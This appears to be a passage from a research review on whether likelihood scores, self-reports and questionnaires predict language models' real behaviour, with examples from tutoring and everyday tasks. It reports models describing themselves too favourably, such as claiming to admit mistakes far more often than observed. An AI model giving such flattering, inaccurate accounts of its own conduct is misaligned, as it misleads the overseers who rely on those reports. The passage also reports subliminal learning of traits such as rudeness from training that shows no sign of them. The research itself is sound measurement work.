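Here ℓ is the summed log-likelihood, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant the developer chooses. The expression in braces is the change in the summed likelihood margin. New pairs are therefore a better test than training pairs, but if people or models wrote them the same way as the training pairs, they may still share the wording and style that the model learned to separate.

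The loss depends only on the difference between the two likelihoods, so it can improve even when both likelihoods fall. Suppose training changes the likelihoods in the earlier example as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of guiding reply | −12 | −15 |
| Log-likelihood of direct answer | −4 | −14 |
| Margin | −8 | −1 |

With β = 0.1, training lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.40 and moves the margin strongly toward guidance, but it also makes the guiding reply about 20 times less likely. The combined probability of the two texts falls from 1.8% to about one in a million. The loss doesn't determine where the lost probability went, so it could have gone to better hints or to other direct answers, such as "It's the chloroplast."

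In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin and colleagues call a fall in the preferred response's likelihood "likelihood displacement" and show that the lost probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. In a simple case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations, and removing such pairs reduced it. Two tutoring replies about the same plant cell could easily have representations that similar.

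The example in the table also shows that a model can improve its loss and still rank the pair wrongly, because the direct answer remains more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models assign the preferred response the higher likelihood. Most of the leading preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly in common datasets, where guessing would give 50%. This ranking accuracy correlated strongly with the win rate of the model's written replies while the model was still close to its starting point. This gives some support for using likelihood measures early in training, but not after the model has changed a great deal.

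*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) found that higher likelihoods for preferred responses, and wider margins over the dispreferred ones, didn't necessarily improve what models wrote and could make it worse. Slightly lower likelihoods tended to go with more varied output, which helped on unfamiliar prompts.

Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* offers one explanation of where the lost probability goes. Training against a response that is already unlikely tends to move probability to whatever the model already found most likely, and away from almost everything else. If a tutor's most likely opening leads to a direct answer, training against an unusual direct answer could make the usual one more common.

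A researcher can detect some of these problems by reporting both likelihoods as well as the margin. In Sonkar and colleagues' tutoring perplexities, for example, DPO made the hints more likely in all three models, so displacement did not affect the scored hints. We still can't tell from these likelihoods whether it affected other hints, or what the models wrote instead of the solutions.

### A rule for switching to sampled answers

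Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, stop using likelihoods as evidence of behaviour once the likelihoods fall past a set limit. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training that contains no visible sign of it. A small student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge given a favourite animal scored them. The student received only the scores, and the rules barred it from writing the animals' names.

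The researchers trained each student twice from the same starting point, with judges that favoured different animals, such as sloths and lemurs. They measured the log-likelihood margin between the two names in 40 fixed answer templates, and calculated the shift as half the difference between the two runs' changes in that margin. After 80 training steps, 18 of the 46 usable combinations of model, judge, type of list and animal pair met their criteria for a shift towards the judge's favoured animal. The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two names' likelihoods differed between the runs by about 7%.

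Kim and Choi also scored how likely each animal's name was to start an answer to ten open questions, to see whether the preference affected the students' answers. But the training made students favour typical outputs, so names that were already unlikely as a first word became even less likely. The margin between two such names is a weak guide to the answer, because the student will usually begin with something else.

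They therefore used these likelihoods only if the average log-likelihood of the two names had fallen by no more than 0.45, a drop of about 36% in their typical probability. It had fallen further in 25 combinations, and for these the rule was to judge behaviour from sampled answers. The limit is specific to this experiment, but researchers running other experiments should also check that the reference responses are still plausible before interpreting the margin between them. In the tutoring example above, the log-likelihood fell by 3 for the guiding reply and by 10 for the direct answer, so the rule would exclude the margin.

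Few of the shifts appeared in the answers. The open-question likelihoods shifted in three of the 21 combinations where the researchers considered them usable. Sampled choices changed in two of the twelve combinations they tested, by less than one percentage point on their measure. After correction for the number of tests, even the clearer of these two results could easily be due to chance, and one of them wasn't among the 18 combinations with an established shift in the margin.

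The size of the shift didn't predict whether the choice would change. In one comparison, the margin between "sloth" and "lemur" moved twice as far as the margin between "warbler" and "slug", but sampled choices changed only for the second pair. Kim and Choi attribute this to the form of the word. The shift for warblers and slugs extended to the capitalised singular, which the student would use to begin a direct answer, but the shift for sloths and lemurs didn't.

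The results also depended on how the researchers counted sampled answers. They counted an answer as a choice only if its first word was one of the two animals. In one combination, training changed which animal the student mentioned first without changing its direct answers, so a program that searched the whole reply for names would have recorded a preference that was absent from those answers.

Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They report that rudeness and harshness reached the student's answers, but "answers" here means the likelihoods of possible answers and the choices those likelihoods imply. Those choices shifted by at most one percentage point. The effect may still matter if longer training makes it larger, but this result doesn't show that a person talking to the student would find it noticeably ruder.

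## How well the measures match behaviour in realistic use

Most of the tests described so far use one prompt and one reply. In practice, a request often starts a conversation, and the behaviour that matters to the user may appear only after several turns. To test whether a measure predicts behaviour in practice, researchers need records of whole conversations that begin with realistic requests and include a user who replies.

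### Profiles of models on everyday tasks

When a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use, one model may ask which device the child has, while another may give instructions for several devices. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make choices like this one, using 23 behavioural axes with three to five labels each. One axis records whether the model asks the user questions before its first full answer, after it, both or never.

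Eighteen models each carried out 86 everyday tasks three times, producing 4,644 recorded runs. The models could search the web, run code and ask the user questions. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, answering questions, and could ask for up to two revisions. The researchers based its writing style on real chat logs, and human annotators rated its messages 4.55 out of 5 for naturalness on average. These runs are much closer to everyday use than a single prompt is, although no real person needed the answers.

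A judge model labelled every run on each axis three times. The researchers chose this model by comparing four candidates with three human annotators on 17 runs. The best candidate agreed with the human majority in 83.5% of the 364 cases where there was one. It may agree slightly less often on new runs, because the researchers selected it for its score on these cases.

A model's profile is the share of each label on each axis. The profiles were fairly stable across tasks. When the researchers built profiles from two separate halves of the tasks, a model's profile from one half was closer to its own profile from the other half than to any other model's about 90% of the time. The profiles are therefore a reasonable standard for testing measures that take fewer resources.

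### A likelihood probe that scores descriptions

The researchers tested one such measure, a likelihood probe, on the open-weight models GPT-OSS 120B and three sizes of Gemma 4. They asked each model a question about one axis, such as whether the assistant proposes next steps after its answer, without listing any options. They then scored each label's definition, such as "Provides no next step or follow-up offer", as a continuation.

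Each definition's score was its mean log-probability per token, and the researchers converted the scores on an axis into shares that add up to one. They compared these shares, *r*, with the observed shares, *p*, in two ways. Mode agreement is the percentage of axes on which the highest-scoring label was also the model's commonest behaviour. Similarity measures how much the two distributions overlap:

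similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |*r*ₖ − *p*ₖ|, summed over the labels *k* on an axis.

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table also includes self-reports, in which the models answered multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour.

| Compared with observed behaviour | Mode agreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood probe, four models | 28.3% | 0.492 |
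| Self-reports, same four models | 45.7% | 0.434 |
| Self-reports, 14 models | 50.9% | 0.479 |
| Random answers, 14 models | 33.3% | 0.581 |

The probe did no better than chance. Its similarity to observed behaviour was lower than that of random answers, although the random baseline covers 14 models and the probe only four. The 33.3% mode agreement for random answers is a generous baseline because ten random answers per question often tie for first place, and the researchers counted a tie as a match if any tied label was correct. A single guess per axis would be right about 25% of the time, given the number of labels. Across 92 combinations of model and axis, the probe found the most common behaviour 26 times, about three more than single guesses would.

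The next-step guidance axis shows why one measure of closeness isn't enough. Its similarity was 0.697, the third highest of the 23, but the probe identified the most common behaviour in only one of the four models. Suppose a model offers no next step in 50% of runs, several in 20%, one in 20% and a vague invitation in 10%. If the probe gave these labels 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%, the similarity would be 0.70 even though the probe had the wrong behaviour as most common. This axis is also only loosely related to tutoring, since a model that states the answer and then suggests further exercises would count as offering next steps.

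The probe missed very strong tendencies on some axes. The four models adapted their answers to the user's circumstances in roughly 86% to 98% of cases, but the probe scored a different label highest for three of them. It did identify each model's most common behaviour for emoji use and for when to ask the user questions.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers corrected for length. Labels chosen by summed log-probability matched those chosen by mean log-probability on only 30.4% of axes, and on 13% for GPT-OSS.

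A more basic problem is that the probe scores descriptions of behaviours, not examples of them. A model helping a parent would never write "Provides no next step or follow-up offer". The probability of that sentence depends on how well it reads as an answer to a question about assistants, so the probe is more like a questionnaire than like Sonkar and colleagues' perplexity test of tutors, which scored an actual hint and an actual solution. The probe's failure is therefore only weak evidence against scoring example replies. For a better test, a researcher could take a point in the recorded runs where models behave differently, then score one reply that asks the user a question and one that proceeds without asking.

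The researchers also trained the smallest Gemma model on likelihoods directly, using direct preference optimisation to favour Claude Opus 5's runs over Gemma's own. On 17 other tasks, the model's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training and 0.607 after, a difference that was not statistically significant. The profiles alone can't show whether this brief training failed to change the likelihoods much or changed them without changing the behaviour.

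### What models report about themselves

Self-reports matched the most common behaviour more often than the probe did, but they were wrong on about half the axes. The researchers asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and told the models to describe their usual behaviour rather than the ideal.

The reports also contained little information about the individual model. On average, a model's answers matched its own most common behaviours 50.9% of the time and those of the other 13 models 48.7% of the time, so the reports seem mostly to describe a typical assistant. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as its answers matched its own behaviour 56.5% of the time and that of the other models 31.8% of the time.

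Some of the models' self-descriptions were too favourable. In 96.4% of responses, the models said that they explicitly admit their mistakes when revising an answer, but they did so in only 22.9% of observed cases. On next steps, their most common answer was that they offer one specific suggestion (46.4%), but they did this only 10.9% of the time. However, most responses also said that the models don't show any check of their first result, so a bias towards favourable self-description can't explain every answer.

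### Questionnaires and replies to realistic queries

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open-weight models standard questionnaires about values and personality. They compared the results with a "generation-probability profile" based on 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, so the study does not compare self-reports with generated behaviour.

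Each query came with five responses written in advance. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how closely each response matched their own thinking. A response counted as expressing a value, such as security, if people who scored higher on that value tended to identify more with the response. For each model, the researchers summed the token log-probabilities within each response, then averaged these sums for each value or trait.

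Song, Choi and colleagues measured the likelihoods that models assigned to responses the models had not written. The resulting profiles clearly disagreed with those from questionnaires. Two questionnaires about values ranked the values similarly (an average correlation of 0.74), and two personality questionnaires agreed about as well (0.77). The correlations between questionnaires and likelihoods were only 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for personality. These results can't show which of the two measures, if either, matches what the models write. The researchers acknowledge that their score doesn't capture how these tendencies appear in free text, which they avoided grading because labelling it for values is prone to error.

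Some of their results suggest that the disagreement with the questionnaires comes partly from the likelihoods. If a model had a stable preference for security, responses expressing security should have had similar likelihood scores, but they varied about as much as randomly grouped responses. When the researchers scored the same responses by people's ratings, grouping them by value explained 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% for random groups. The responses therefore contained a weak signal that did not show up in the likelihoods. Either the models have no such stable preferences, or differences in length and wording hide them. Dividing by length did not remove the disagreement, but it would not remove the effect of wording.

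The researchers also gave the models personas and compared the resulting changes in their values with differences between groups of people in a European survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It averaged 0.60 for the main values questionnaire and −0.03 for the likelihoods. The likelihood results for opposing personas were similar in size but opposite in sign, at −0.59 for male and 0.62 for female, and −0.69 for right-wing and 0.65 for left-wing. One explanation is that any persona changed the likelihoods in much the same way. Differences between men and women in the survey point in opposite directions, so the same change would match one group and run opposite to the other.

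The supplied responses were also somewhat unnatural for the models. The researchers had each model write ten responses to a query, then ranked these and the five supplied responses by likelihood. The best supplied response had an average rank of 5.7. If the supplied responses had been as likely as the model's own, that average would have been between 2 and 3.

The case against the questionnaires is stronger. Models could usually tell which value or trait a questionnaire item measured, but could almost never tell which one a response to a query measured. When the researchers rewrote the personality items to make their purpose less obvious, all eight models answered items about the same trait less consistently.

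### Advice scored against people's choices

Taubenfeld and colleagues had models write replies, and their method allows a direct comparison with people. In one scenario, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit being afraid too or to hide it. Each model wrote 20 replies at temperature 1. Its score was the share of replies that a judge matched to the action showing the tested trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness.

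For each of 2,262 scenarios, ten people from a pool of 550 also chose an action. The researchers defined the distributional gap as the absolute difference between the share of people who chose an action and the share of model replies that recommended it. If five of ten people would admit the fear and a model recommends admitting it in 19 of 20 replies, the gap is 45 percentage points. The researchers also measured directional alignment, which is whether the model leans the same way as the people, but only for scenarios where at least 80% of the people agreed.

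When people were evenly divided, a model's replies still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. When 80% to 90% of people agreed, even the best models chose the action most people rejected in 15% to 20% of scenarios. Many smaller models did little better than chance.

The judge agreed with the researchers on all 100 replies they checked. Matching a reply to one of two opposite actions is much easier than deciding whether a hint gives too much away.

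The prompt told models to commit to one action, so the results can't show how often they would hedge without that instruction. Agreement with people also doesn't establish whether the measurement is accurate, because a model's advice could differ from most people's and still be what it gives users every day. Each test had only one turn, and the researchers would need longer conversations to check the measured rate against use.

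### Tutoring tests and real students

A tutoring benchmark can have a similar weakness even when it grades generated replies accurately. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* compared conversations from four benchmarks with conversations between real students and five deployed chatbots. It reports analysing 9,490 chats, although its counts for the nine datasets add up to 9,098.

The judge scored each tutor message from 1 (direct telling) to 5 (the most guidance). It also scored the student's uptake from −1 to +1. Uptake is high when a student answers the tutor's question or tries the suggested step, and low when the student ignores it and asks for something else. The table gives the range of dataset averages.

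| Conversations | Datasets | Guidance, 1 to 5 | Student uptake, −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring benchmarks | 4 | 3.02 to 3.97 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Deployed chatbots told to guide | 3 | 2.43 to 4.05 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Deployed chatbots without that instruction | 2 | 1.41 to 1.67 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

Among the deployed chatbots, the highest scores come from a dataset of selected examples of good use. In the other two datasets where chatbots were told to guide, average guidance was below 3 and average uptake was below 0.4, lower than in any benchmark.

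These figures show that the benchmarks contain few students who resist guidance. In one chat from a deployed tutor, the chatbot gave hints until the student demanded the answer, and then revealed it. A test that graded only the earlier messages would have rated this tutor highly. The figures do not show that a given tutor guides less once real students use it, because the datasets differ in subject and people played the tutor in some of the benchmarks.

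The mix of user messages in a benchmark could have a large effect on the measured rate. Suppose a tutor gives hints in 90% of its replies to students who follow its lead and 30% of its replies to students who press for the answer. In a benchmark where 95% of the student messages are cooperative, it will give hints in 87% of its replies. If only half of real students' messages are cooperative, the rate in use will be 60%, even though the judge made no mistakes and the tutor did not change. Likelihood scores have the same weakness if researchers compute them only for replies to cooperative messages.

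More guidance didn't reliably lead to more uptake. The correlation between them was almost zero in the benchmarks and 0.31 to 0.35 in the two groups of deployed chatbots. The researchers call this link negligible, which slightly understates it, though most of the variation remains unexplained. The correlation also doesn't show whether guidance makes students cooperate or cooperative students are easier to guide.

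Students who ignore a hint aren't necessarily learning less. One student may need a direct answer to continue after working on a problem for hours, while another may ask for one only to avoid the work. The judge sees the same request in both cases, because any earlier effort happened outside the chat.

### Guidance and exam results

Exam results can provide some evidence about learning that a judge's score can't. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini gave to 203 students in a university course on artificial intelligence. The students could use the model for programming assignments but not in exams. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

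Their five-level scale runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for minimal help to 4 for a complete solution.

| Level | Type of reply | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Complete solution | 55.2% |
| 3 | Explanation the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| 2 | Hint | 0.3% |
| 1 | Prompt to think or try | 2.0% |
| 0 | Minimal help | 2.2% |

A classifier assigned these levels and matched the human labels in 75.3% of test cases. Most mistakes confused the top two levels. In a sample of 300, it labelled 57 complete solutions as explanations and made the opposite mistake nine times, so the true share of complete solutions is probably above 55%. The combined share of explanations and solutions is more reliable. These conversations come from the same course dataset as one of the two deployments without guiding instructions. A different judge gave that deployment an average guidance score of 1.67 out of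 5. Both results show that the model rarely used hints.

After receiving an explanation, students asked conceptual questions in 40.5% of their next messages, compared with 26% after receiving a complete solution. After a complete solution, their most common next message was another request to write something.

Exam scores were not clearly related to the amount of help students received. Students' earlier marks and the kinds of messages they had sent explained between 12% and 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the exam. Adding the average level of help raised this by only one to two percentage points, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. Students who received more direct help scored slightly higher on the first two exams and slightly lower on the third.

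The study provides only weak evidence about whether guidance helps students learn. Almost every reply was an explanation or a solution, so the study could hardly compare students who received hints with students who didn't. Weaker students may also have asked for more direct help, in which case differences in results could reflect their ability rather than the help they received. Lee, Park and colleagues therefore treat whether the tutor's replies changed and whether students learned more as separate questions. A course could test the second by randomly assigning students to a guiding tutor or a direct one and comparing their results in exams taken without a tutor.
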